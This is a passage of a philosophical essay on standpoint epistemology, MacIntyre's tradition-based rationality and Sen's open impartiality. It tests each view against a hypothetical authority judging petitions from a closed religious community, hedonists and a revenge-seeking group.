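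Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò raised a more practical objection to deference in his essay *Being-in-the-Room Privilege* (2020). People who want to defer to the marginalised usually defer to whichever members of a marginalised group are in the room. But getting into the room takes education, money or connections, so those members may have little in common with the worst-off in their group. The authority would face this problem too. If it asked the religious community to explain its way of life, the community would probably send an elder. He might truthfully describe generations of persecution by outsiders, and the authority might defer to him for that reason, without having learned anything about the children.

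Recent work adds emotions to the discussion. Mossner (2025), in *Epistemic and Affective Advantages of Being Oppressed*, argues that philosophers have treated the feelings of oppressed people merely as a contribution to knowledge, although oppression can also bring affective advantages. Walter and Mossner (2026), in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*, use the philosophy of emotions to argue that feelings play a crucial role in revealing facts about the world. For example, an employee may feel angry after a meeting and only later realise that a colleague took credit for her idea. But slaveholders were also angry when abolitionists insulted them, so anger is at most a reason to check whether there was an injury.

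### A model in which it helps to be ignored

Jingyi Wu (2022), in *Epistemic advantage on the margin*, found a different source of advantage, which doesn't depend on any special experience or skill. In her computer model, agents try to learn which of two options is better. They all know that option A succeeds half the time, but not whether option B succeeds slightly more or slightly less often. In fact, B succeeds more often. Each agent starts with a random degree of confidence, between 0 and 1, that B is better. In every round she tries B if her confidence is above 0.5 and A otherwise, shares her results, and updates her confidence by Bayes' rule. Agents learn nothing new from trying A, so if they all give up on B, they keep choosing the worse option forever.

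Wu divides the agents into two groups. Marginalised agents take account of everyone's results, while dominant agents ignore what marginalised agents report. She ran the model 10,000 times for each combination of settings, with between 3 and 18 agents. The marginalised group found the truth more often and sooner than the dominant group, and chose the better option more often along the way.

The marginalised group finds the truth more often than the dominant group. This follows from the set-up, because whenever the dominant agents discover that B is better they keep trying it, and the marginalised agents see the results and learn the same thing. More interestingly, except on very easy problems, the marginalised agents also do better than they would in a community where everyone listens to everyone.

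An invented case shows how this can happen. Take three dominant and three marginalised agents, each 70 per cent confident that B is the better option. B succeeds 60 per cent of the time if it is better and 40 per cent if it is worse, so each failure multiplies the odds in favour of B by two-thirds and each success multiplies them by one and a half. B is in fact better, but when all six try it once, only one dominant agent succeeds. If they all listen to one another, they each count five failures and one success, their confidence drops to about 32 per cent, and nobody ever tries B again. But if the dominant agents ignore the other group, they count only two failures and one success, and their confidence is still about 61 per cent. They keep trying B and will probably get better results. The marginalised agents, who had given up on B, see these results and can change their minds.

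The marginalised agents benefit when the dominant group ignores their reports, but the community as a whole finds the truth less often and more slowly than one in which everyone listens. When Wu made the dominant agents discount the reports instead of ignoring them, both groups found the truth equally often, but the marginalised group still found it faster.

The model shows only that an advantage could arise in this way, not that any actual group has one. In a commentary published with Wu's presentation of the work in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, Kevin Zollman discusses how hard it is to tell when a network model applies to a particular social system. Wu's agents are honest, they all face the same question, and nobody has taught the marginalised ones to distrust their own results. Above all, the marginalised agents receive the dominant group's evidence, and Wu acknowledges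 that her results do not cover groups without this access. A cleaner who overhears the managers' meetings may fit the model, but the children of the closed community don't, because the adults both ignore what they think and keep outside information from them. Being ignored gives these children no advantage in understanding what life is like elsewhere. Someone who grew up in the community and later left would be a much better example of an outsider within.

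### The bias paradox

If every judgment is situated, it is hard to see how feminists can criticise sexist science for being biased. Louise Antony named this difficulty the bias paradox in *Quine as Feminist* (1993). It goes as follows:

1. Every judgment reflects some bias.
2. If bias is a fault, every judgment has that fault, including the feminist's.
3. If bias is not a fault, it is no criticism of sexist science to call it biased.

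So the criticism either counts against the critic too or has no force. Helen Longino and Susan Hekman made a related objection to the claim that some standpoints are better than others. Any such ranking needs a standard, but a neutral standard would mean that not everything is situated, and a standard that belongs to one of the standpoints would make the ranking circular.

Antony replied that some biases are good. A child learning to talk hears a limited number of sentences, and countless grammars would fit them. She can learn the language only because she is biased towards trying some grammars before others. On Antony's view, a bias is good if it leads us towards the truth and bad if it leads us away from it, and we have to investigate to find out which biases are which.

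This removes the contradiction, because the argument uses "bias" in two senses. In the first step, a bias is anything that influences a judgment beyond the evidence, and in this sense everybody is biased. But when feminists call a theory biased, they mean that something improperly influenced it, and a judgment can be free of a particular improper influence. To sort good biases from bad, however, we need some independent sign of the truth. Scientists often have one, since predictions succeed or fail. The authority has no similar way to check whether a preference for art over simple pleasure is a good bias, so Antony's reply helps much less with values than with facts.

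Nagel made a more general argument in *The Last Word* (1997). Suppose a critic claims that every judgment merely expresses the position of the person who makes it. If her claim also only expresses her position, the rest of us have no reason to accept it, and if she means that it is true for everyone, at least one judgment does more than express a position. Nagel thought every wholesale attack on objective reason fails in the same way, because the attacker has to rely on reasoning she takes to be valid and not just customary in her group. He made a similar but more cautious argument about ethics. If I learn that I believe in equality only because of my upbringing, I still have to decide whether people *are* equal, and I can do this only by thinking about the moral question itself.

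This argument is convincing against a thoroughgoing relativist. But Haraway and Harding are not relativists. Harding mentions the old theory that women's wombs wander about their bodies when they study mathematics, and she insists that this is not as true as its denial. Nagel's argument also proves less than a defender of the impartial standpoint might like. It shows that we can't stop relying on reason, but people who rely on it may still disagree about the hedonists for ever. And learning where a belief came from can properly reduce our confidence in it. If the members of the authority found that only people with their sort of education thought a life of simple pleasure a waste, they would still have to consider whether it was one, but they should be less sure of the answer. (MacIntyre, who thinks that standards of reason belong to traditions, answers the relativist differently.)

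### Whether the replies bring impartiality back

Kristina Rolin blames the paradox on the assumption that a standard for comparing standpoints needs a foundation that no social situation has influenced. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, she draws on the philosopher Michael Williams, who holds that people in any inquiry may take some beliefs for granted until somebody gives them a reason for doubt. Social situations influence these beliefs too, but the parties can use them as a common standard until someone in the dispute challenges them. For example, two economists who disagree about whether housework belongs in the national accounts can both assume that the hours spent on it can be counted. This works only as far as the parties share beliefs. The elders of the closed community and a girl who wants to leave may agree that she would lose her family by going, and still disagree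 about whether this makes her unfree.

Longino expects objectivity from communities instead of individuals. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990), she asks that a scientific community provide recognised places for criticism, have some shared standards, change its beliefs in response to criticism and treat its members as intellectual equals. Nobody has to be free of bias, because people with different biases will catch one another's mistakes. This answers her objection about circularity, since nobody needs to decide in advance whose standpoint is best. Her method works less well for assumptions that the whole community shares, so both Longino's method and Harding's seem necessary.

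Quill Kukla argues that a fact can be objective without being equally visible from everywhere. A radiologist sees a fracture where most people see a grey smudge. Her particular history enables her to see it and helps justify her belief that it is there, but the fracture exists regardless of that history. Kukla holds that gender or race can similarly put people in a position to perceive something real. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks situated knowledge must be subjective. But someone who only imagines a fracture may feel just as certain, and we trust radiologists partly because surgeons find fractures where radiologists report them.

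All three replies keep some form of impartiality. Rolin does so openly, since she wants a standard of impartiality supplied by the context. Longino's community has to judge a criticism without regard to the critic's sex or wealth, and ignoring such irrelevant grounds is a form of impartiality. Kukla allows that some people are better placed to see things than others, but a radiologist, whoever she was, would lose her authority if surgeons kept finding healthy bones where she had reported damage. Harding rejected value-neutrality because she thought it implied that ideas can escape history. Yet she wanted results that favoured neither sex, and she valued objectivity because it separates how a group would like the world to be from how it is.

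None of this is a problem for standpoint theorists, since they were criticising the view from nowhere and can reject it while keeping the plainer idea of not favouring anyone. They also improve on that plainer idea. A judge who gives a landlord's and a tenant's accounts of a damp flat equal weight, merely because each is one person's word, ignores a relevant difference. But standpoint theorists cannot also claim to do without impartiality, because they need it to explain why ignoring the tenant is wrong.

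### From social facts to acceptable values

Knowing how a hierarchy works sometimes helps people judge which values are acceptable, though even a large advantage in that knowledge might not. If the authority requires every community to let its members leave, it has to know whether they really can, and people who have tried to leave are the best witnesses. Values can also rest on factual mistakes. Men once argued that women should not govern because they were incapable of it, and that argument failed when women governed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Richmond Campbell the view that value judgments can be true and that evidence can vindicate feminist ones. If he is right, knowledge of social facts will quite often help people judge values.

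In other cases, more facts would not settle the disagreement. Suppose two women have spent their whole lives in the closed community. One thinks its discipline gave her life meaning, and the other thinks it ruined hers. They are in the same social position and may know the same facts about it. Harding accepted that marginalised lives conflict, and she recommended starting inquiry from many of them. This is a good way to collect questions, but the authority can't use it to decide which woman to agree with.

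A standpoint theorist might reply that the contented woman suffers from false consciousness. She may, since people who have never known an alternative often accept what they have. But if the authority treats her agreement with its view as insight and her disagreement as delusion, her testimony can never change that view. It would need separate evidence, such as whether she still thought the same after living elsewhere for a year. The hedonists are an even harder case, because their contented minds would have no complaints and no pattern of injuries to discover by comparing notes. A critic who thinks somebody has wronged them by making them so easy to satisfy is relying on her own view of what a good life contains, and no social position is enough to justify that view.

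The third group shows most clearly that people can be good at one kind of judgment without being good at the other. Its members want to punish the descendants of people who may really have persecuted their ancestors. They may know more than anybody else about how the persecution worked, who profited from it and how the profits passed down the generations. Anyone who wants to write its history or prevent it from happening again should start by asking them. But the same history gives them a strong motive for revenge, and knowing exactly what was done to their ancestors doesn't make them better at judging what they may do to children who had no part in it.

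## MacIntyre's argument that standards of reason belong to traditions

Feminist standpoint theorists argue about who is well placed to notice things, but they mostly assume that people with the same evidence can tell a good argument from a bad one. Alasdair MacIntyre (1929–2025), a philosopher from Glasgow, thought that people who disagree about justice often have no shared way of doing this. In *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988), he argued that standards of good reasoning belong to traditions. By a tradition he meant an argument that people carry on over generations, with its own texts, authorities and ideas of what counts as a good reason. He also argued that one tradition can turn out to be rationally better than another. If he was right about both, the authority can't judge the three petitions from a standpoint outside every tradition, but its rulings need not be arbitrary.

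MacIntyre's earlier book *After Virtue* (1981) had described modern moral debate as relying on fragments of older moralities. In *Whose justice?*, a review in the London Review of Books, Bernard Williams explained that MacIntyre considered discussions of inequality, abortion or the death penalty a waste of time because we share no coherent set of ethical ideas that could settle them. Many readers took this for relativism. According to *Considering Whose Justice?*, an essay by a Muslim philosopher, MacIntyre wrote the 1988 book largely to correct them.

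### Rival justices and rival rationalities

MacIntyre spends most of the book on the history of Greek, Christian, Scottish and liberal thought, but the argument he draws from it is short:

1. People who disagree about what is just usually also disagree about practical reasoning, which is reasoning about what to do.
2. Anyone who argues that one account of justice is better than another has to rely on some account of practical reasoning.
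3. The principles of reasoning that everyone accepts, such as those of elementary logic, are too few to settle the dispute.
4. Examples can't settle it either, because each side describes the examples in terms of its own theory.
5. So no neutral standard ranks the rival accounts of justice.

Suppose a merchant buys up grain during a famine and sells it at a huge profit. For Aristotle, justice means giving people what they deserve, and a city has to agree on which goods matter most before anyone can say what that is. Practical reasoning starts from a correct view of what is worth pursuing. The merchant is therefore unjust and also reasons badly, since a wise person knows that unlimited gain is no part of a good life. David Hume thought that reason can't tell people what to want, only how to satisfy their passions, and that the rules of justice exist because everyone does better when people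 keep them. A follower of Hume might call the merchant unjust for breaking a useful rule, but would not accuse him of a mistake in reasoning. Observing the merchant more closely wouldn't settle the disagreement, because the Aristotelian would still see a failure of reason to govern greed, while the Humean would see a strong desire and a competent calculation of how to satisfy it.

People divide over the hedonists' petition in the same way. If reason only serves desires, contented minds that want only simple pleasure have no reason to want anything else, but if reason can discover which ends suit a creature, their makers may have given them the wrong ends.

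Liberals claimed they could avoid such disputes. A liberal state would let people pursue their own ideas of the good as long as they left others free to do the same, without saying which life is best. MacIntyre replied that liberalism had itself become a tradition. Liberals have their own canon, and they picture the reasoner as an individual with preferences who bargains with others. He claimed that their overriding good is simply the survival of the liberal order. If he is right, a rule that every community must let its members leave is a liberal rule, and the closed religious community could fairly say that the authority had judged it by the standards of another tradition.

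Quinn (1991), in *MacIntyre, Whose Justice?*, thinks MacIntyre got liberalism wrong. Liberals are individualists, so they can hardly regard a political order as always the overriding good. More importantly, John Rawls had argued by 1985 for liberal institutions without assuming that a liberal life is the best kind. He started from the fact that citizens of modern democracies hold many incompatible views of the good, and he hoped each group could find its own reasons to support the same basic rights. Quinn's example is the Jesuit John Courtney Murray, who used Catholic natural law to defend the American separation of church and state. Quinn adds that a government that tried to impose one account of the good on such a population would have to become a police state.

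This is a good defence of liberal institutions, but it makes them acceptable to several traditions without making them neutral. Murray's Catholics had reasons of their own to accept the separation, whereas the elders of the closed community may have none for letting the children go. If the authority insists that they be let go anyway, it will have to argue that the children's freedom matters, so it can't claim to be neutral.

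MacIntyre's account of liberalism is also incomplete. Martha Nussbaum, in The New York Review of Books (December 1989), complains that he attributes Hume's view of reason to nearly all modern liberals and ignores Kant, who had a very different view and influenced Rawls far more.

### How a tradition develops and breaks down

MacIntyre describes the life of a tradition in three stages. At first, people defer to certain texts and authorities without question. Then they notice faults, because the texts conflict, events don't turn out as the texts led them to expect, or strangers arrive with other beliefs. Finally, some of them reformulate the tradition to deal with these faults. For example, the founder of the closed community may have promised that the faithful would always have enough to eat. After a famine, the elders might decide that he meant spiritual food, and look for other passages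 to support this reading.

MacIntyre calls reasoning of this kind tradition-constituted, because people learn from their tradition how to reason. He also calls it tradition-constitutive, because those who solve the tradition's problems change the standards the next generation learns. Lutz (2019), in *Narrative and the Rationality of Traditions*, emphasises that MacIntyre intends this as a general account of inquiry. It covers physics and Confucian ethics as well as the Catholic philosophy MacIntyre came to hold.

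Sometimes the repairs stop working. People keep arguing but make no progress by their own standards, and each new solution exposes another contradiction. MacIntyre calls this an epistemological crisis. His 1977 essay *Epistemological Crises, Dramatic Narrative, and the Philosophy of Science* begins with everyday cases. A man believes that his colleagues value him highly, and they suddenly fire him. Another man applies to join a club whose members he believes are his friends, and they blackball him. Having been so wrong about this, each man has reason to doubt how he interprets everything else people do.

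To recover, he needs a new story that explains both what was really going on and how he could have misread it. For a whole tradition, MacIntyre sets three conditions:

1. The new scheme of ideas must solve the problems that had defeated the old one, and do so in a systematic way.
2. It must explain why the old scheme couldn't solve them.
3. It must do both while keeping some fundamental continuity with the beliefs that had defined the tradition.

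The second condition rules out lucky guesses and convenient changes of subject. If the elders drop the promise about food and never mention it again, they remove the contradiction but learn nothing about how it arose, so they have no reason to expect their other readings to be sounder.

MacIntyre thought that people should come out of a crisis more modest. He contrasts Hamlet, who learns that his standards of judgment may themselves be at fault, with Jane Austen's Emma, who recognises her error and then becomes completely confident in her new beliefs. He remarks that most philosophers have been like Emma.

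### How a rival wins by the loser's standards

A rival tradition may meet the first two conditions when the tradition in crisis can't. Its adherents then solve the problem and explain why the old tradition couldn't, in a way that the old tradition's members ought to find convincing by their own standards. The third condition isn't met, because accepting the solution means giving up beliefs that defined the old tradition. *MacIntyre, Narrative Rationality and Faith* concludes that such a conversion can be a step towards greater intelligibility rather than an irrational leap.

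One of MacIntyre's examples is Galileo's victory over late medieval physics. Aristotle had taught that whatever moves needs something to keep it moving. This fits a cart, which stops when the ox stops pulling, but an arrow flies on after it leaves the bow. Aristotle suggested that the air pushes it. In the fourteenth century Jean Buridan objected that a smith's wheel keeps turning after the smith lets go, although it stays in one place and leaves no gap behind it for air to rush into. He proposed that the smith gives the wheel an "impetus", which keeps it turning until resistance wears it down. Others who adopted the idea disagreed about whether impetus also fades by itself. They still assumed that something must keep a thing moving, and now placed it in the arrow instead of the air.

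Galileo stopped looking for a cause that keeps bodies moving. He held that a body moving along a level surface would keep its speed if nothing hindered it, so only its speeding up or slowing down needs explaining. The arrow and the wheel then present no special difficulty. He could also explain why earlier physicists had gone wrong. Nearly every moving thing they had seen was losing speed to friction or the air, so they naturally thought that motion runs out unless something renews it. A follower of Buridan wanted one account that covered carts, arrows and wheels. Galileo's account was better by that standard, but accepting it meant giving up the principle on which Aristotle's physics of motion rested.

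MacIntyre concluded that we can't say why one theory is better than another without telling this kind of history. The abstract of a reprint of his essay on epistemological crises contains a strong version of the claim, that physics presupposes history. The claim is plausible for the arrow. Galileo's law by itself does not explain why intelligent people believed something else for so long. Without that explanation, a follower of Buridan could suspect that the new physics merely answers different questions.

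### Whether morality has any such victories

Physicists can roll balls down slopes and time them, but it is harder to find a moral tradition that has lost in this way. Nussbaum takes a small example from Aristotle. The city of Cyme had a law that required a court to convict a defendant of murder if the accuser could produce a certain number of his own relatives as witnesses. The people of Cyme presumably wanted to punish murderers and spare the innocent, so they could see that the law was bad without adopting anybody else's idea of justice.

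MacIntyre's main case is much more ambitious. Christian scholars in thirteenth-century Paris had to deal with two impressive bodies of thought. Augustine had taught that the human will is disobedient and that people need God's grace to live well. Aristotle, whose works had only recently become available in full, thought most people could live well with a good upbringing and some effort. Thomas Aquinas fitted much of Aristotle into an Augustinian framework, and MacIntyre held that the result was rationally superior to both.

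Nussbaum grants that MacIntyre gives an Augustinian reasons to accept Aquinas, but complains that he gives an Aristotelian none. Augustine thought original sin shows itself above all in sexual desire. Aristotle thought that people are naturally drawn to virtue, and that a person who took no pleasure in sex would be "far from being a human being". Nussbaum calls the circularity of MacIntyre's argument "breathtaking", because he tries to show that Aristotle's ethics is defective by pointing to a defect in human nature that only Augustine's followers believe in.

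A defender could do somewhat better than that. Aristotle struggled to explain how someone can know perfectly well what she ought to do and not do it. The ancient Greeks had no concept that corresponds exactly to the Christian idea of the will. If the will can refuse what reason recommends, the puzzle becomes easier, and an Aristotelian might admit this by his own standards. But accepting this idea about the will would give him no reason to believe in inherited guilt, or to agree with Aquinas that the Pope has legitimate authority over kings.

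Abedi Renani (2013), in *Explaining and Evaluating Alasdair MacIntyre's Notion of Tradition-Constituted Rationalities and Justices*, concludes that rival traditions do not acknowledge the superiority of Aquinas's philosophy by their own standards. That doesn't refute MacIntyre's general theory, since people may fail to recognise a defeat, as some astronomers did after Copernicus. But he needs some way to distinguish people who refuse to admit defeat from people who have not been defeated, and ethics offers far fewer practical results to use as evidence.

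### The relativist and the perspectivist

MacIntyre's theory is meant to answer two opponents, the relativist and the perspectivist. Trenery (2014) explains in *Alasdair MacIntyre, George Lindbeck and the Nature of Tradition* that both start from the premise that there is no foundation outside all traditions. The relativist infers that, because standards of justification apply only within a tradition, nobody can have a compelling reason to choose one tradition over another. The perspectivist goes further and denies that any tradition is entitled to call its beliefs true and its rivals' false, seeing traditions instead as complementary ways of looking at the same world.

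MacIntyre replies to the relativist that people can find that their own tradition has failed. Aristotelian physicists, for example, reached a point where a rival tradition explained their difficulties better than they could. This could not have happened if each tradition's standards served only to approve of that tradition. So people can sometimes choose rationally between traditions.

MacIntyre replies to the perspectivist that the traditions really contradict each other. Photographs of the front and back of a house can both be accurate, but Hume said that reason can't direct the passions and Aquinas said that it can, so they can't both be right. Someone who regards both views as useful perspectives has stopped believing either. MacIntyre also distinguishes what is true from what a person is entitled to assert at a given time. By the best standards of his day, an astronomer in 1300 was entitled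 to say that the sun goes round the earth, but it was never true. People who argue within a tradition are trying to say what is true, even though their grounds come from a particular time and place.

MacIntyre admitted that the reply to the relativist leaves much unsettled. He wrote that very different traditions have coexisted for very long periods without resolving their disagreements. Quinn doubts that either the followers of Aristotle or those of Kant will defeat the other side in the foreseeable future. A relativist could therefore retreat to the claim that many disputes, including most of the important ones in ethics, have no rational solution.

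MacIntyre tried to block this retreat by asking which tradition, if any, the relativist belongs to. If she belongs to one of the rival traditions and it is not in crisis, she is committed to its standards and can't consistently say that they are no better than the others. If she belongs to no tradition, she has no standards and can't argue for anything. Quinn pointed out that she may instead belong to a third tradition that has no part in the dispute. A natural scientist, for example, might argue that experiments can bring physicists to agree but that nobody can test a moral theory by experiment, so some moral disputes must remain undecidable. This argument isn't very strong, since mathematicians agree without experiments, but MacIntyre had claimed that the relativist could not have any argument at all.

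John Haldane went further, arguing that someone inside a tradition might notice that others reason by entirely different standards and conclude that relativism best explains why. *Considering Whose Justice?* reports that MacIntyre accepted this point and agreed that his case against relativism needed amending. He relied instead on the observation that every major tradition presents its central claims as true without qualification. Adherents who stop claiming this have less motive to investigate why their rivals disagree, and so are less likely to discover their own mistakes. This is a sensible reason to keep arguing, but it doesn't show that the argument will ever be settled.

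Trenery calls this measure of superiority retrospective. The history of a dispute can show that a tradition has failed, but it can justify a surviving one only provisionally, since its adherents may be unable to resolve the next crisis. For the authority, a long record of successful argument therefore counts in favour of a value system but never proves it correct. Petitioners with a new system, like the hedonists, may have no such record.

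### Whether the theory applies to itself

MacIntyre says that every standard of reason belongs to a tradition, and critics have asked whether this applies to his own theory. If the theory doesn't depend on any tradition, it is a counterexample to itself. If it belongs to MacIntyre's tradition, people in other traditions seem to have no reason to accept it. The problem resembles the bias paradox. Julia Annas raised doubts of this kind about his whole conception of a tradition in *MacIntyre on Traditions* (1989). Seipel's *In defense of the rationality of traditions* (2015) argues that several more recent commentators who have pressed the dilemma are mistaken. Micah Lott had already replied in *Reasonably Traditional* (2002) that critics who accuse MacIntyre of contradicting himself misunderstand both his position and what it is to justify a claim.

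The defenders seem to be right that there is no contradiction. The charge confuses where a claim comes from with whom it holds for, as Young does when she infers "not universal" from "situated". People in other traditions can examine the mostly historical evidence for MacIntyre's theory and see whether their own past fits it.

It is less clear that his test gives all traditions the same chance. Abedi Renani doubts that reasoning can depend on traditions if the members of one may have to acknowledge that a rival is superior. He argues that refuting relativism requires some substantial standards of reason independent of every tradition. Nussbaum similarly observes that MacIntyre relies on logical consistency, which belongs to no single tradition. MacIntyre could concede this much, since he allowed that every rational being must accept some principles, such as those about the relations between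 wholes and parts, and claimed only that these were not enough to decide the disputes.

But his conditions require more than consistency. A tradition can enter a crisis only if its adherents admit they have a problem and think they ought to solve it by argument. Suppose the elders of the closed community teach that doubt is a temptation and contradictions are mysteries. By their own standards they never fail, so no rival can defeat them. MacIntyre would think poorly of such a tradition, because he admired traditions whose members respond to challenges. But that preference depends on valuing open argument, which the elders do not. The authority may reasonably value open argument too, but it would be judging the elders by a standard they reject.

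### Translating between traditions

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that radically different schemes of thought are impossible. In his view, we can recognise somebody's noises as a language only by interpreting most of them, which requires assuming that the speaker believes mostly what we believe. We would have no reason to think that a speaker had a scheme of ideas at all if we could translate nothing she said, and any speaker we can translate shares enough with us for us to compare our views with hers.

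MacIntyre's answer depends on people who learn two languages from the inside, as a child might. *More about MacIntyre* (2006) describes his example of someone in Ireland in 1700 who was at home among both the native Irish and the English plantation owners. In Irish, one town was Doire Colmcille, the oak grove of Saint Columba. In English it was Londonderry, after the London companies that had settled it. Both names referred to the same place, but an Irish speaker who used the first was also making a claim about whose town it was. Someone fluent in both languages could understand each community and see what a speaker of one language could not say in the other without a long explanation.

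Davidson's argument rules out total failures of translation, but MacIntyre needs only partial ones, and these can be explained. One paragraph was enough to explain the two names in English, and Nussbaum can tell modern readers that the Greeks had no exact equivalent of the will. In his review of *Whose Justice?*, Bernstein accordingly takes MacIntyre to deny that traditions are sealed off from one another. That denial helps MacIntyre against the relativist, but it also makes his claim that there are "rationalities rather than rationality" less drastic than it sounds, because two traditions that a bilingual person can compare have a good deal in common.

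For the reasons standpoint theorists give, someone who knows both traditions is more likely to come from the weaker side, like Patricia Hill Collins's "outsider within". The authority therefore shouldn't expect to find such a person among its own members.

### Whom a tradition leaves out

Susan Moller Okin, whose view from everywhere Young criticised, asked what MacIntyre's traditions could offer a woman. In *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989), she objected that he writes "he or she" when presenting thinkers who excluded women from the life they described. Aristotle thought that women should not govern and that some people were slaves by nature. MacIntyre believed that Aristotelians could remove such views without damaging the rest of the theory. Okin replied that the rest of the theory depends on the exclusion, because citizens in Aristotle's city have leisure for politics and philosophy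 while women and slaves do the work. If women and slaves become citizens too, Aristotelians have to explain who will do that work and change their account of the best life.

This kind of change might be what MacIntyre meant by reformulating a tradition. Okin's objection weakens his test more than it weakens Aristotle's prospects. A tradition's adherents discover a problem only when somebody who counts as a participant in the argument raises it. The Aristotelian tradition made progress by its own standards, but those standards were faulty. For two thousand years, Aristotelians could regard their account of the household as a success because the people it served badly did not write the commentaries.

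Nussbaum makes a related objection to MacIntyre's treatment of authority. MacIntyre praises rational debate, but defends the Scottish universities that appointed only orthodox professors of philosophy, and thinks they were right to deny Hume a chair. He attacks the English for interfering with Scottish traditions, yet approves when the Pope imposes his authority on Irish bishops. If institutions can keep dissenters out, a tradition may seem to have answered every challenge when it has kept some from being raised.

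MacIntyre partly corrected this. Lutz describes how, in *God, Philosophy, Universities* (2009), MacIntyre blamed enforced conformity for the intellectual sterility of early modern universities, including Catholic ones. He didn't conclude that debate could do without institutions, since somebody has to train the next generation and pay for the books. But it follows that we have little reason to credit a tradition's claim to have survived criticism until we know who was allowed to criticise it.

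Nussbaum and Abedi Renani both look for common ground outside the traditions. Nussbaum finds it in Aristotle, who compared the customs of Persia, Sparta and other places and based his list of virtues on experiences that all people share. Everyone faces death, for example, so people from different cultures can at least argue about what it means to face it well. Abedi Renani starts from human vulnerability. He thinks that people's needs for food and security, and for higher goods such as self-respect, can support a minimal morality without any agreement on the final purpose of life. He adds that when he moved from a religious Muslim community to secular Australia, he found that people there also honoured truthfulness, promises and charity.

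An ethics built on shared human experience works well against the third group, since nobody needs a theory of the good life to see that its victims would suffer. It works less well for the hedonists, who petition to create minds that lack most human needs and may never fear death. Human experience is little help in judging whether such minds would live well.

### A Muslim philosopher's reading

*Considering Whose Justice?* is one of the more sympathetic responses to the book, and it exposes a difficulty that hostile reviewers missed. It recommends MacIntyre to two groups of Muslims. Some intellectuals, too impressed by the West, deny that Islam contains any absolute truths that people can grasp. Some religious scholars insist that its truths are self-evident, without noticing that this can't persuade anyone from a tradition where those truths aren't self-evident. MacIntyre offers both groups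 the alternative of developing Islamic thought until it can explain the successes and failures of its rivals.

The essay mainly criticises MacIntyre for ignoring Islam altogether, so that wherever he writes "religious", a reader could substitute "Christian". In *Marxism: An Interpretation*, written when he was 23, he criticised Christianity for accommodating itself to the powerful. According to the essay, he never explained how a Christian should answer this criticism. The essay argues that Islam, which began as a political movement as well as a spiritual one, has a better answer, and that MacIntyre's method therefore defends Islam better than it defends Catholicism.

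Two careful philosophers use the same test, and each finds that his own religion does best. One of them may have applied the test badly, so this is not a contradiction. But the verdict depends on which problems a tradition is supposed to have solved, and each philosopher takes his list from his own tradition. A secular liberal would add others, such as how to treat people who leave the faith. The authority would get a fairer comparison if it let each petitioner name problems for the others to answer, but it would still have to decide which answers were good enough.

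The essay also gives examples of traditions that supposedly lost by their own standards. On its account, the people of Rome accepted Christianity, and the people of Iran accepted Islam, because they saw that their old traditions could progress no further. Some converts may well have reasoned this way, but many people had other reasons to convert. Roman emperors had begun to favour Christians and later banned pagan sacrifice, and Islam reached Iran with a conquering army. The number of conversions is therefore poor evidence about which side had the better argument.

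### Rivals that do not survive

MacIntyre's test compares traditions by what their adherents can explain and solve, so it works only while each side still has adherents. Nussbaum remarks that no moral system has wiped out local traditions more thoroughly than Christianity. The followers of most of those traditions can no longer reply. As Lutz notes in discussing *After Virtue*, wars and plagues can have the same effect, because they kill the people who know how to carry on a practice and destroy their tools and writings.

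Aquinas's philosophy is nearly an example. In 1277 the authorities in Paris and Oxford condemned a number of Aristotelian teachings, including some of his. His ideas became dangerous to defend, and two Franciscans, John Duns Scotus and later William of Ockham, set the questions for the generations that followed. If MacIntyre is right, the better tradition lost its influence without being refuted. In 1879 Pope Leo XIII called for its revival, but by then few people had studied Aquinas closely for decades. The revival was possible only because his manuscripts had survived, and scholars had to edit them before they could teach him properly. The new textbooks made him harder for many students to understand.

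An authority that divides up the long-term future could do more lasting damage than the bishops of 1277. If it gives a value system no share and that system's last adherents die out, nobody may be left to point out that the winners have run into a problem the losers knew how to solve. Survival alone is not enough, because if each system received a sealed share and never heard from the others, all of them could last forever without anyone learning which was better. If the hedonists received everything and filled it with minds that could not be dissatisfied, their system could go badly wrong without ever facing another crisis.

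## Whether impartiality is parochial in its reach or its origin

MacIntyre's test can make a tradition look better than it is if the tradition kept its critics out of the argument. Amartya Sen found a related fault in theories of fairness, first in a 2002 article and then at greater length in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). A group can be scrupulously fair to its own members and still go wrong because it never consulted outsiders. Sen calls impartiality closed if the procedure draws only on the judgments of the group the decision is for, and open if it can, and sometimes must, draw on outsiders' judgments too. Rawls's original position is closed, because the people behind the veil are citizens of one society. Sen considers Smith's spectator open, because a fair-minded person from anywhere can take that role.

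Sen distinguishes two reasons for listening to someone. Members of a group are entitled to a hearing because the decision is theirs, while a stranger with nothing at stake may deserve one because she notices what the members have missed. The authority might learn a good deal about the closed religious community by taking advice from a woman who grew up in a similar one on another continent, although its ruling will never affect her and she would have no part in making it.

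These points concern the reach of impartiality. A critic can also object to its origin, arguing that even a procedure that gave everyone on earth a hearing would follow one culture's custom. The two objections need different evidence, and a procedure that answers the first may leave the second unanswered.

### Outsiders and shared prejudices

Closed impartiality can ignore people whom a decision harms, a fault Sen calls exclusionary neglect. One country's trade policy may ruin farmers in another who had no say in it, which Sen describes as "vexation without representation". Rawls proposed a second original position, in which representatives of different peoples agree on how to treat each other. Sen replies that many dealings across borders are not dealings between peoples. A transnational corporation belongs to no single people, and an American feminist who wants to help women in Sudan may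 be acting as a fellow woman rather than on behalf of the United States.

Thomas Pogge and others would put all the world's inhabitants behind one veil of ignorance. Sen thinks a social contract on that scale is deeply unrealistic. Riley, in *Against Sen Against Rawls on Justice*, answers that the contract is hypothetical, so it is unclear what is unrealistic about it. Riley seems to be right. We don't have to gather everyone to ask what they would accept if they didn't know which country they lived in, and a follower of Rawls can correct this kind of neglect by widening the group.

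Widening the group does less to correct procedural parochialism, Sen's name for prejudices that the whole group shares. The veil of ignorance hides which citizen each person is, but people behind it still rely on what they take to be general facts about society. Sen borrows Smith's example of the ancient Athenians, who practised infanticide. Even Plato and Aristotle supported it, because they did not know of societies that managed well without it. Athenians behind a veil would not know whether they were rich or poor, but they would all still believe that a city has to leave some of its infants to die. Rawls deliberately treated his society as having no relations with any other, to keep out "distracting details". Sen asks whether the ideas and experience of people in other societies are among those details.

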